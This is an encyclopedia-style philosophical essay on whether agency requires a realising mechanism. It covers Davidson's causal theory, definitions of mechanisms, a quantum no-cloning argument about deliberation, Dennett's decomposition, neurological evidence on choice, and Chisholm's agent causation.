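# Whether agency requires a mechanism

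## What "agent", "mechanism" and "without a mechanism" mean

In the philosophy of action, an agent is something that does things for purposes, rather than something that things merely happen to. People are the usual example. Suppose a woman comes home after dark and switches on a lamp. One explanation is that she wanted to read and believed that pressing the switch would give her light. Another is that cells in her brain fired, signals travelled down her spinal cord to her arm, muscles contracted, and her finger pushed the switch, which closed a circuit and lit the bulb. Both explanations can be true. Most people who explain the action by her purpose assume that there is also an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles.

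Does an agent need a mechanism? Could something switch on a lamp because it wanted light if it had no brain, program or other working parts by which it wanted, believed and decided?

The question comes up in several fields. On human choice, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what more there is to raising an arm than the arm's upward movement. Believers treat gods and spirits as agents without supposing that they have brains, and *The God of the Philosophers and the God of Religion* stresses that believers think of God as a personal but supernatural agent even if they never defend the view. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether an organism's parts explain everything it does. People also disagree about whether there is an agent in machines, even though engineers built the mechanism. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* contests the long-standing assumption in AI research that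 agency is purely a property of an individual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reports that some philosophers who draw on Kant object to the usual approach because it looks for "mechanistic, or causal" explanations of agency from an objective standpoint, when philosophers should study agency from the standpoint of the one who acts. That phrase equates two terms that are worth distinguishing, because a cause without a mechanism is one of the possibilities in dispute.

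### Agents, actions and basic actions

In a very loose sense, anything that affects something else is an agent, such as a fire that burns a log. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird are agents in a stronger sense, which is the one at issue here. Philosophers have mostly focused on an even narrower category, *intentional action*, which is what someone does on purpose and typically for a reason.

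The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the *standard conception* of agency to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson and gives it two core claims: that intentional action is more fundamental than action in general, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. An agent, on this conception, is a being that can act intentionally. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. The man has done one thing, which has four descriptions. Alerting the prowler counts as his action because the same event was intentional under another description, flipping the switch. In another of Davidson's examples, a man who empties his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, has spilled the coffee as an agent although he did not mean to spill coffee.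 If the coffee spills because somebody jiggles his hand, he has not acted.

This conception doesn't mention brains or programs. Causes inside the agent are part of a further claim, the causal theory of action, which holds that an action is intentional because the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that one can hold the standard conception and reject the causal theory. So a person can accept the standard conception and still leave open what, if anything, has to be inside an agent.

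The standard conception of agency may be too demanding. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. A bacterium could count as an agent if an agent is "something that does things for purposes", but probably not if an agent is "a being that can act for reasons".

The woman turned on the lamp by pressing the switch, and she pressed the switch by moving her finger. Moving her finger was a *basic action*, meaning an action that the agent does not do by doing something else. Davidson calls such actions "primitive", and he thought that they are all bodily movements, if one is generous about what counts as a movement: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Which actions are basic can vary with the occasion. Raising an arm is usually basic, but *Action and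 aberration* describes a woman who lifts her left arm with her right, and in that case raising the left arm is not basic.

A basic action is one that the agent does not perform by performing another action, but it may still depend on a great deal of physiology. Davidson considered the objection that moving my finger is not basic, or "primitive", because to do it I must contract certain muscles and perhaps also make something happen in my brain. He allowed that the premises might be true but denied that the conclusion followed, because making those events happen is the same act as moving my finger, not a separate act that causes it. The agent knows the act under some such description as "whatever it takes to make my finger move", and can know this much without knowing that he has a brain. So when people say that they "just do" such things, this is poor evidence that nothing in them makes the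 action possible.

### Mechanisms inside the agent and beyond it

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Most later writers start from this definition. One of the paper's examples is the way one nerve cell signals to another. The sending cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The organisation is where the entities are and the order in which things happen; if the cells were too far apart, the molecules would not reach the receptors.

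Two of their cautions matter for agency. A mechanism need not work by pushing and pulling, as levers and cogs do. They also do not claim that every explanation describes a mechanism, so on their account an explanation that cites purposes is not defective merely because it describes none.

Later definitions are looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a "minimal" version that philosophers have broadly adopted, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This version no longer requires regularity, so a mechanism can work only once, and a choice that nobody ever repeats could still have one.

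A mechanism can be "responsible for" something in two ways. It can *produce* a result at the end of a chain of causes, or it can *underlie* something that a whole system does, as processes in the brain underlie remembering. A similar distinction applies to agents. An agent's *realising mechanism* is the mechanism inside it by which it perceives, remembers, chooses and plans. A *connecting mechanism* is the chain of causes that leads from the agent's decision to its effect in the world. In the lamp case, the brain circuits with which the woman wanted light and decided to get it belong to the realising mechanism. The motor nerves, muscles, switch and wiring belong to the connecting mechanism, which is therefore partly inside her body.

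An example in Pruss's *Divine willing* (2025) illustrates the division. Someone deliberates between making a brownie and a smoothie, forms an inner intention to make the smoothie, moves his body, and ends up with a smoothie, with each stage causing the next. A realising mechanism would have to account for the deliberation and the intention, and a connecting mechanism for how the intention leads to the smoothie.

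An agent could lack a connecting mechanism but have a realising one, or the reverse. If a woman with an ordinary brain lit the lamp just by deciding that it should be lit, and nothing passed between her head and the bulb, she would have a realising mechanism but no connecting one. If a ghost with no inner workings pushed the switch, the wiring would work as usual, but there would be no realising mechanism. A *mechanism-free agent* is an agent that, like the ghost, has no realising mechanism, whether or not a mechanism connects it to the world. Stories about telekinesis and spells are mostly about missing connecting mechanisms, so they are little help in deciding whether an agent could lack a realising one.

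Lacking a history is also different from lacking a mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the question of how someone came to have a form of cognition, which requires facts about development (such as the growth of the hippocampus or interactions with parents), from the question of how the capacity works. A being that came into existence this morning with an adult brain would have no such development, but it would have a realising mechanism.

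In *event causation*, one event causes another, as when a finger's movement causes a switch to close. When we call a thing a cause, this is usually short for a claim about event causation. Davidson points out, for example, that "the brick broke the window" can be expanded to "the brick's movement caused the breaking of the window". In *agent causation*, the agent itself causes an event, and this does not reduce to events in the agent causing it. Agent-causal theories hold that actions involve agent causation.

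Either kind of causation could occur with or without a mechanism. If the telekinetic woman's decision lit the bulb directly, one event would have caused another with no organised parts in between. An agent that causes its actions in the irreducible way might still have a complete, active brain.

### Four things that "an agent without a mechanism" can mean

People who speak of agents without mechanisms may mean any of four things: the mechanism is unknown, it exists but is irrelevant to whether the thing is an agent, it is non-physical, or there is no mechanism at all. The agent lacks a mechanism only in the last case, and arguments for the other three are easy to mistake for arguments for that one.

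For most of history people explained one another's actions, often quite well, with no idea what a nerve cell does. This is a good argument that one can know somebody's purpose without knowing the mechanism, but it doesn't show that people acted without one. Machamer and colleagues describe how a "missing arrow" in a diagram, an activity that nobody can yet specify, leaves a gap in the explanation. That gap is in what scientists can say about the process, which may itself be complete.

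The claim that mechanism is irrelevant is about what makes something an agent. A well-known way to reach it is through Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Suppose an observer predicts a human chess player and a chess program equally well by asking which move would serve each of them best. She may decide that both are agents and that it makes no difference whether they run on neurons or silicon chips. It does not follow that a player could have no mechanism at all. Similarly, a bridge can be stone, steel or rope, because what makes it a bridge is that people can cross on it, but it has to be made of something.

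Bailey (2020), in *Magical Thinking*, begins from the theist's claim that God is an immaterial thinking being. If such a being exists, not every agent needs a physical mechanism. But an immaterial agent could have a mechanism of another sort. A ghost, for example, might have a memory that stores things, a faculty of sight that supplies it, and a will that selects among the options they present, all of them immaterial. The ghost would then have entities and activities in an orderly arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms, some writers on physicalism insist that the parts of a mechanism be physical. Others identify parts by what they contribute to the phenomenon, and on that view the ghost has a realising mechanism. Showing that minds are immaterial would therefore not by itself show that they have no mechanism.

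The clearest candidate for an agent with no mechanism of any kind is the God of theologians who hold that God is simple, meaning that God has no parts. A mechanism takes several parts working together, so it seems right that a simple being has no mechanism. It does not follow that a simple being could choose anything. Pruss drew up his stages after a correspondent asked him to explain how it could, and he says that he is still not happy with his answer. Nor does it follow that mechanisms are irrelevant to the agents that have them, since a brain injury can take away a person's ability to plan even if God plans without a brain.

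### How strong the claim is

"Agency requires a mechanism" can also be a stronger or a weaker claim. The strongest version is that this is true by the meaning of "agent", just as a widow by definition once had a spouse. Describing an agent without a mechanism would then be a contradiction. Whether it is depends on the definition of "agent". Neither "something that does things for purposes" nor the standard conception mentions a mechanism. The definition of minimal agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 comes much closer to requiring one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, they require an agent to adaptively regulate its interactions with its environment and maintain itself through its metabolism. A spirit without parts has no metabolism, so it would not be an agent under this definition. But this kind of definition settles the question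 by stipulation, and someone who believes in such a spirit and uses "agent" in its ordinary sense has no reason to adopt it.

A claim about everything possible is weaker. Nobody could learn from the meaning of the word "water" that water contains hydrogen, yet on a widely held view, nothing without hydrogen could be water. Agency and mechanism might be related in the same way. Someone who thinks so can grant that the story of the empty ghost makes sense and still deny that such a ghost could exist. To answer this view, one would have to show that the ghost is possible, and philosophers dispute how far being able to imagine something shows that it is possible.

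A still weaker claim is that every agent we have reason to believe in has a realising mechanism. This claim allows that ghosts are possible, so imagining one does not count against it. Only evidence about actual agents does. Two people who agree about all of human physiology may therefore disagree about the claim, since a theist who thinks she has good reason to believe in a simple God will reject it, and an atheist may accept it. The theist's exception may be limited to God. Bailey argues that theism, with its one immaterial thinker, does not support the view that human beings are immaterial thinkers too. Each of the stronger forms of the claim implies the weaker ones, but refuting a stronger form does not refute the weaker ones.

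## The view that every agent must be realised by a mechanism

Those who think that every agent is realised by a mechanism mostly argue from what agents can do. Unlike a stone, which rolls downhill whatever lies at the bottom, an agent acts differently depending on its situation and what it wants. They argue that nothing could do this without inner states that work together, and that such states are a mechanism.

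### From control to mechanism

A shopkeeper hears two prices, 27 and 35, and a few seconds later writes down the total, 62. If the second price had been 36, she would have written 63. If she had wanted the difference between 27 and 35, she would have written 8.

1. What she writes depends on which prices she heard and on what she wants.
2. By the time she writes, the sounds have died away. So something in her must differ according to the prices, and something must differ according to her goal. These are states that carry information about her circumstances and her goal.
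3. Neither state settles on its own what she writes, so they must act together. There are also states in between: 7 and 5 make 12, so she puts down 2 and keeps 1 in mind to add to 2 and 3.
4. States that interact in an organised way to produce behaviour are a mechanism.

Finding a route takes more information. A taxi driver has to keep track of where she is, how the streets connect and where her passenger wants to go. If a bridge closes, she updates that one item and works out a new route using the rest. If the passenger asks for the hospital instead of the station, she changes the destination and keeps what she knows about the streets. Whatever stores the street layout must therefore be able to stay the same while whatever stores the destination changes, and something must combine the two.

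An opponent is most likely to deny the fourth step. A mechanism has parts, but a thing can be in several states without having several parts. An electron has no parts as far as physicists know, yet its energy and the direction of its spin can both vary. Someone who believes in a partless soul can say that knowing the prices and wanting the total are two states of one undivided soul. The defender will reply that the driver knows thousands of facts about streets and can forget or correct any one of them without disturbing the others. The defender will call things parts if they vary separately and do different jobs, even if no one could cut them out. The opponent may answer that this gives the soul a structure but no components, and she is right on a strict reading of "parts".

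One could also deny the second step, which assumes that the past affects the present only through something that lasts in between. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell took seriously the possibility of "mnemic causation", in which a past experience helps to cause a present memory with no stored trace to link them. I know of no good reason to believe this happens, but the idea is not contradictory. So the argument from control does not show that a mechanism is part of the meaning of "agent". It supports the claim about every possible agent only for people who already think that lasting traces and parts are necessary. It gives much better support to the weakest claim, about the agents we have reason to believe in, because those agents seem to store what they learn.

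Some philosophers and roboticists reject talk of inner information for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they explain skilled activities such as driving or improvising jazz by dispositions to respond and by direct guidance from the situation, without mental representations. This is plausible when the agent can perceive the situation, but less so for the shopkeeper or for somebody planning next year's holiday. In any case, rejecting inner representations does not mean rejecting mechanisms, since a robot that steers by responding directly to obstacles still has sensors and motors.

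Could the shopkeeper just have an answer stored for every case? There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which is manageable. For numbers of up to ten digits there are about 10²⁰ pairs. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, make the same point about choosing between walking to campus and taking the bus. A table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, appointments and goals. To cope with combinations it has never met, a system has to keep track of how rain affects walking and how delays affect the bus. They cite a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment. These results concern what kind of mechanism an agent needs, since a table and something that looks up its entries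 would be a mechanism too. (Whether a machine that ran on a table would be intelligent is a separate question, which Ned Block raised with an imaginary machine now known as Blockhead.)

### What deliberation demands of a physical system

Adlam and colleagues then ask which physical systems could deliberate at all. They say an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose I can walk or take the bus, and the chance of rain is 0.8. If getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth +5, walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, so I should take the bus if its expected utility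 is higher than −3.

To compare walking with taking the bus, I have to consider the same situation twice, once with each choice. That amounts to copying the information about the situation. Brains and ordinary computers copy information easily, but a purely quantum system cannot. Adlam and colleagues call a system purely quantum when its quantum states have not settled into the definite alternatives of everyday life. This settling, which physicists call *decoherence*, happens when a system interacts constantly with a large environment.

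The obstacle is the *no-cloning theorem*, and its proof is short. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies the two simple states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what the machine does to a combination is the same combination of what it does to each piece. From α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it must therefore produce α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. But two real copies would be

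α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩,

and the two expressions agree only if α or β is zero.

A purely quantum agent could not copy unknown states of its surroundings into a model. It could take such a state out of the environment, but the state would then no longer be there to act on. Adlam and colleagues next suppose that the environment contains as many identical copies as the agent needs, so the agent can try each of two actions on a separate copy. But linearity also rules out any process that would always compare the results and carry out only the better action. In general, the agent ends up applying a mixture of the two.

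Imperfect copying doesn't help much. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, the probability that it would pass a test for being the original. The best process for making two equally good copies of any quantum bit gives each a fidelity of 5/6, and fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A state picked at random has an average fidelity of 1/2. Adlam and colleagues also tried four small circuits on 26 states and measured how close each circuit brought them to a target state. The average fidelity was around 2/3. Given perfect copies, a circuit that tested only one action did as well on average as one that compared two.

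These problems disappear if the agent knows in advance that its surroundings will always be in one of a known set of clearly distinguishable states, because it can copy those states perfectly. Decoherence produces such states in the everyday world, which explains how brains can deliberate. It is harder to see how a theory that locates choice in undisturbed quantum states could work, such as Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that quantum computations in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells, underlie consciousness. Adlam and colleagues argue that if nothing in the quantum circuit specifies which set of states its information comes in, the circuit cannot copy that information to deliberate. If the set is specified and the circuit uses only those states, they argue, the quantum part seems redundant.

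This constraint is real but limited. The three conditions describe deliberation like ours, and Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields need other concepts of agency, so a bacterium might be an agent without meeting these conditions. One could also say that a circuit that does better than chance is a poor agent rather than no agent. They disagree because they think an agent picks the single best action, but they leave open whether somebody could build a better circuit. Most importantly, the theorem applies only to things that obey quantum mechanics. It therefore supports a claim about physically possible agents that deliberate, rather than all possible agents, and would not cover an immaterial soul.

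### Acting because of a reason

Another argument starts from what it is to act for a reason. In the early 1960s many philosophers believed that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) with overturning that consensus.

Suppose the woman who switches on her lamp wants to read, and also wants her neighbour to know that she is home. Either desire would justify pressing the switch, but she presses it only in order to read. Davidson holds that the desire to read is the reason she acted on because it caused her action. He defines an agent's "primary reason" as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind together with a belief that this action is of that kind, and he claims that the primary reason causes the action. His opponents said that giving a reason explains an action by fitting it into a larger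 pattern. Davidson replied that cause and effect are one such pattern, and that anyone who has a different one in mind has to say what it is.

The reason must cause the right result in the right way. Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett the case of a man who shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The killer wanted the death and brought it about, but hardly in the way he intended. The chain of causes goes wrong outside the agent in that case, whereas in Davidson's own example it goes wrong inside him. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused exactly the movement that would have satisfied them, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers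 call these *deviant causal chains*.

The usual repair is to require that an intention guide and sustain the movement as well as set it off. Most defenders of the causal theory now say this, according to Buckareff (2025) in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. A climber who lets go deliberately can open his fingers slowly and tighten them again if he changes his mind, but once nervousness has loosened his grip, changing his mind may do nothing. Guidance of this kind seems to need something that registers how the movement is going, compares this with the plan, and corrects the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such model of motor control, in which the motor system uses copies of its own commands to predict the movement, then compares the prediction with the intended movement and with feedback from the senses. Adlam and colleagues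 note that researchers have linked disruption of these copies to the disturbed sense of agency in schizophrenia.

How an intention causes a movement can matter even when the movement always matches the intention. Buckareff discusses Christopher Peacocke's story of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and produces the motor impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intends, but only because the neurophysiologist has decided that it should. John Bishop, who analysed such cases in 1989, concluded that the man has at best indirect control of his body.

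Deviant chains show that the manner of causation matters where there is a chain, but they don't show that there must be a chain, so they don't establish that agents need mechanisms. The deviance occurs in the steps between a decision and a movement, and if a decision moved a finger directly, there would be no such steps. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right manner of causation, but he did not conclude that any particular mechanism was necessary. Some critics think the climber's case lacks the agent himself, who seems to disappear from a story about events causing events.

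The causal theory is a theory of what agency is, so if it is true, it holds for every possible agent. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, an agent is a being with the "right functional organization", in which certain mental states would cause certain movements in the right way. This comes close to requiring a mechanism, but a ghost's beliefs and desires could also cause its movements. Concluding that the ghost has a mechanism again requires the disputed inference from having organised states to having parts.

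### Breaking the agent into simpler parts

Explaining a mind by what goes on inside it faces an old objection. If I see because something in my head looks at a picture, I have explained seeing by seeing, and I still need to explain how the inner viewer does it. Daniel Dennett answered in *Brainstorms* (1978) that inner agents are harmless as long as each is stupider than the whole. He replaces the person with a committee of specialists, and each specialist with a committee of simpler ones, until the remaining jobs are so simple that a machine can do them. Robert Cummins had already described the general method in *Functional Analysis* (1975), where he explains a capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities whose organised exercise amounts to the original one. William Lycan stressed in *Consciousness* (1987) that nature has many such levels, with no single line between the mind's program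 and the hardware.

Addition shows how the method works. Adding 27 and 35 only requires adding pairs of digits and carrying. In binary notation, adding a pair of digits takes two rules: write 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and carry 1 if both are. A simple circuit of switches can follow each rule without any switch understanding numbers. *Reducing Agents*, an essay on the blog LessWrong, describes the levels from transistors through logic gates and adders to whole programs. It also divides an agent into beliefs about the world, a way of valuing states of the world, a way of generating possible actions and a way of choosing between them. In *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a discussion on the same site, one contributor recalls that it seemed mysterious to him that a computer could "take orders" until he learned how a primitive computer works and saw that none of its parts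 takes orders.

A ghost in the body is a poor explanation by this standard. If the ghost sees, remembers and chooses just as the person did, we still have to explain how it does so. *Reducing Agents* adds that people describe ghosts so loosely that a ghost can fit any behaviour.

I think this is a good argument against using a ghost to explain how we choose, but a weaker argument against the existence of ghosts. Analysing addition into switches shows that adding can come from things that can't add, but not that it must. Every explanation also stops somewhere. Physicists don't explain an electron by its parts, and someone who believes in a basic agent may ask why explanation can't stop with an agent too. The best answer is that people who looked for simpler parts have found them in computing and, to a large extent, in neuroscience. That is evidence about the agents we have reason to believe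 in, but not about all possible agents.

The discussion on LessWrong began with a worry that it is circular to call an agent only a useful abstraction, because the abstraction would have to be useful to another agent. One reply proposed more objective criteria, under which a system is driven by a goal if it would get round obstacles to reach it, and has a utility function (an assignment of values to outcomes) if one could change part of the system to make it pursue different goals. An agent without parts might still get round obstacles, so it could have goals by this standard. It could not have a utility function, because it would have no part to change, but defenders of such agents can deny that an agent needs one.

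### Cranes, skyhooks and the supernatural

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett extended the demand for simpler parts from how minds work to where they come from. A *skyhook* is an imaginary hook that lifts things while hanging from nothing. Dennett used the word for any mind or power that is supposed to explain design without having itself come from mindless processes. A *crane* also lifts things, but it stands on the ground, and smaller cranes can build it. Sexual reproduction is one of his cranes, because it speeds up evolution and itself evolved.

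An agent without a mechanism looks like a skyhook, since natural selection works by modifying bodies and this agent has no parts to modify. But a theist will say that God never came into existence, so there is no history for a crane to explain. Whether such a being would be simple enough to be probable is a separate question. Dennett's contrast between skyhooks and cranes is persuasive because, in many cases, people expected a skyhook and biologists found a crane. Like the record of decomposition, it supports the claim about agents we have reason to believe in.

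The historian Richard Carrier (2007), in *defining supernatural*, defines naturalism as the view that every mental thing is "entirely caused by fundamentally nonmental things" and depends on them entirely for its existence. He defines supernaturalism as the view that at least some mental things do not reduce to nonmental things. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Excluding the Supernatural*, calls this by far the best definition of the supernatural he had heard. He contrasts saying that water rolls downhill because it wants to be lower with writing equations that describe only its motion.

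Something can be supernatural in this sense and still have a mechanism. A ghost with immaterial working parts would have a mechanism, but it would still be supernatural if those parts were irreducibly mental. A thinker with no parts, whose thinking did not reduce to anything else, would be supernatural and have no mechanism.

*Richard Carrier and The Supernatural* (2007) objects that the definition doesn't match how people have historically used the word, which belongs mainly to theology. *Naturalism Defined* (2010) objects that it excludes David Chalmers, who holds that consciousness does not reduce to the physical but regards his dualism as naturalistic. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen, whom Carrier quotes with approval, points out that the definition rests on a distinction between the mental and the nonmental, which he set out to improve on. These objections matter little here, because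 a definition doesn't show that the things it classifies are absent. Carrier's more useful claim is that the two possibilities would make the world different in ways we could in principle observe. For example, he says that the human mind is a natural thing if the brain's biochemistry accounts for all our conscious thought and experience.

### What happens to choice when the brain changes

The observations most directly relevant to human agents come from medicine, and some concern planning. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on standard intelligence tests. But when sent on a set of simple shopping errands, the patients were inefficient, broke the rules and left tasks undone.

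Drugs can change what people want. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, some of whom took dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine. A disorder of impulse control, such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, was present in 17.1% of the patients who took these drugs and 6.9% of those who did not. This comparison can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but other doctors have reported patients who lost the urge to gamble after reducing or stopping the drug.

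Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce a desire within seconds. Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients reported wanting to move a hand, an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they denied having done so.

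Believers in a separate mind usually reply that the brain is only the mind's instrument. They would therefore expect changes in the brain to change the mind's behaviour, just as even a good pianist plays badly on a damaged piano. William James, in *Human Immortality* (1898), suggested that the brain might transmit thought rather than produce it, as a prism transmits light.

This reply can be partly tested. If the brain were only an instrument for carrying out decisions, interfering with it should stop people from doing what they want without changing their wants or plans. Some interference is like that. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, a drug that blocks the signals from nerves to muscles, while they kept him breathing. He could not move, but he stayed conscious and afterwards remembered what had happened. In the terms used here, the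 drug had disabled his connecting mechanism and left his realising mechanism working. By contrast, people who wake from a general anaesthetic do not usually report having made plans during the operation that they could not carry out. This evidence is not conclusive, because some may have made such plans and forgotten them. Damaging a piano also does not make the pianist want to play a different tune, but interfering with the brain can change what people want. Some patients on dopamine agonists, for example, start wanting to gamble.

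The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield drew the opposite conclusion from his own operations, and came to favour a mind distinct from the brain. When he made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he reported that stimulation had never made a patient believe or decide something. The later findings on stimulated desires weaken his case, although an urge to move one's hand is different from a decision to move it.

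People often overestimate what the timing of brain activity shows. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, a change in electrical activity in the brain preceded people's reported urge to move by about 350 milliseconds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Schurger and colleagues (2012) proposed and successfully tested a model in which random fluctuations in brain activity determine when people move if they have no reason to choose one moment over another. On that model, the early activity need not be a decision that the brain has already made.

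A defender of the instrument view can improve the analogy by comparing the mind to a ship's captain who relies on radar. If the radar is faulty, he will make different decisions even though his judgement is as good as ever. This explains the effects of drugs and stimulation fairly well, if we think of urges as something the brain supplies and the mind considers. It works less well for patients who know what their errands are but cannot organise them, since organising seems to be the captain's job. To explain these cases, the defender has to say that the mind also needs the brain to plan, and to explain anaesthesia, that it needs the brain to think at all.

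If human beings can't perceive, remember, choose or plan without a working brain, they have a realising mechanism even if they also have souls. Someone who accepts this but defends agency without a mechanism has given up most of the reasons for thinking the mind has none. They can still argue that the final act of choosing has no mechanism, since no one has yet produced that act by stimulating the brain with an electrode.

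Medical evidence strongly supports the claim that human agents have realising mechanisms, and physiology gives similar support for other animals. Machines add little further evidence, because engineers built the mechanisms into them. Extending the claim to every agent we have reason to believe in requires generalising from agents with bodies to any that may exist without them, which many theists will reject.

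## The view that agents are basic causes of their actions

Defenders of agent causation have done the most to develop the idea that a person's final act of choosing has no mechanism. They hold that the agent itself, and not just events in the agent, causes a decision or a movement.

Most defenders of this view look back to Thomas Reid, who in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) reserved the word "cause" for a being that produces changes by its own "active power". Reid thought that only a being with understanding and will has such power, so something like frost is not, strictly speaking, a cause. Scholars disagree about whether he held the modern theory, as Buckareff notes in *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?* (2011). The modern theory began around 1960 with Richard Taylor and Roderick Chisholm, but both later abandoned it, according to *Agent Causation*, a critical study of their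 work.

### Chisholm's dilemma

In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) imagines a man who shoots another. If the man is responsible, it was up to him whether to fire, and he could have refrained.

Chisholm considers a man who fires a gun. If earlier events caused him to fire because a second man forced his finger against the trigger, firing was not up to him. Chisholm thinks it makes no difference if the causes were the man's own beliefs and desires. A weak-willed man who gives way to a flood of desire is no more responsible than a badly built dam that could not have held against a flood. If nothing caused the man to fire, the shot came out of the blue, and that was not up to him either. Chisholm concludes that something other than an event must have caused at least one of the events in the shooting, and that this can only be the man himself.

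G. E. Moore had offered a way out of the first half of the dilemma. He proposed that "he could have done otherwise" means "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to", which can be true even if earlier events determined everything he did. Chisholm replies that the second statement can be true while the first is false. A woman terrified of spiders might be able to pick one up if she chose to, yet be unable to make that choice.

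Chisholm illustrates the agent's role with an example from Aristotle, in which a man moves a stone with a staff. The staff's motion moves the stone, the hand's motion moves the staff, muscles move the hand, and events in the brain move the muscles. Each of these is event causation. But the man himself causes some event, presumably in the brain, that no other event causes.

One might object that the agent does nothing to his brain and may not know he has one. Chisholm answers that someone who picks up a staff also stirs the air and moves a shadow without knowing it. He makes these things happen in picking up the staff, and he makes the brain event happen too. The brain event differs in that it helps cause the staff's motion, while the shadow moves as a result of that motion.

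Chisholm found it harder to answer another objection, that he must explain how the man causing a brain event differs from the event just happening. The difference can't be that the man first performed an act of will, because that act would be another event that needs a cause. Chisholm says only that in one case the man caused the event, and that "there was nothing that he did to cause it". He adds that believers in event causation have the same problem, because they too can only repeat that B was the cause when asked how "B caused A" differs from "B happened and then A happened".

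This is a fair reply to people who think causation is too basic to explain, but a weaker one to people who explain it by regularities or by what would have happened otherwise. The second group can point out that matches usually light when struck and that this one would have stayed unlit if it had not been struck. Chisholm has no similar test for whether the man caused the brain event.

In posing the dilemma, Chisholm also wrongly assumes that an action has no cause if earlier events don't determine it, as Franklin points out in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist* (2016). Radiation can cause a cancer without making it inevitable. Similarly, a woman's desires might cause her decision even though she could have decided differently with the same desires. Philosophers who think free will works like this are called event-causal libertarians. A libertarian,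 in this sense, believes that we have free will and that we couldn't have it if earlier events determined what we do. Defenders of agent causation need another argument to refute event-causal libertarians.

### Where the agent goes missing

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman complained that in the causal theory's account of mental states causing movements, "nobody—that is, no person—does anything", and the person is only the place where the events happen.

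In one of his own examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but he answers his friend's remarks more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made him speak as he did. His motives caused the quarrel, yet he feels that they, rather than he, brought it about.

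Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* (2019), stresses that Velleman thought the usual story was sufficient for action and lacked only what makes human action "full-blooded". To supply this, Velleman added another mental state, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, rather than concluding that agents are basic causes. This desire can add its strength to whichever motive the man has the best reason to act on. When it does, Velleman says, it performs the agent's role, and we may say that the agent intervened. In the quarrel, the desire did not add its strength to the man's motive.

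If he is right, the missing agent is another part of the mechanism. In *Agency and Alienation*, however, Jennifer Hornsby rejects the standard causal story as philosophers usually understand it. She proposes that we recognise the agent's place in the world instead of looking for the agent in the workings of the mind.

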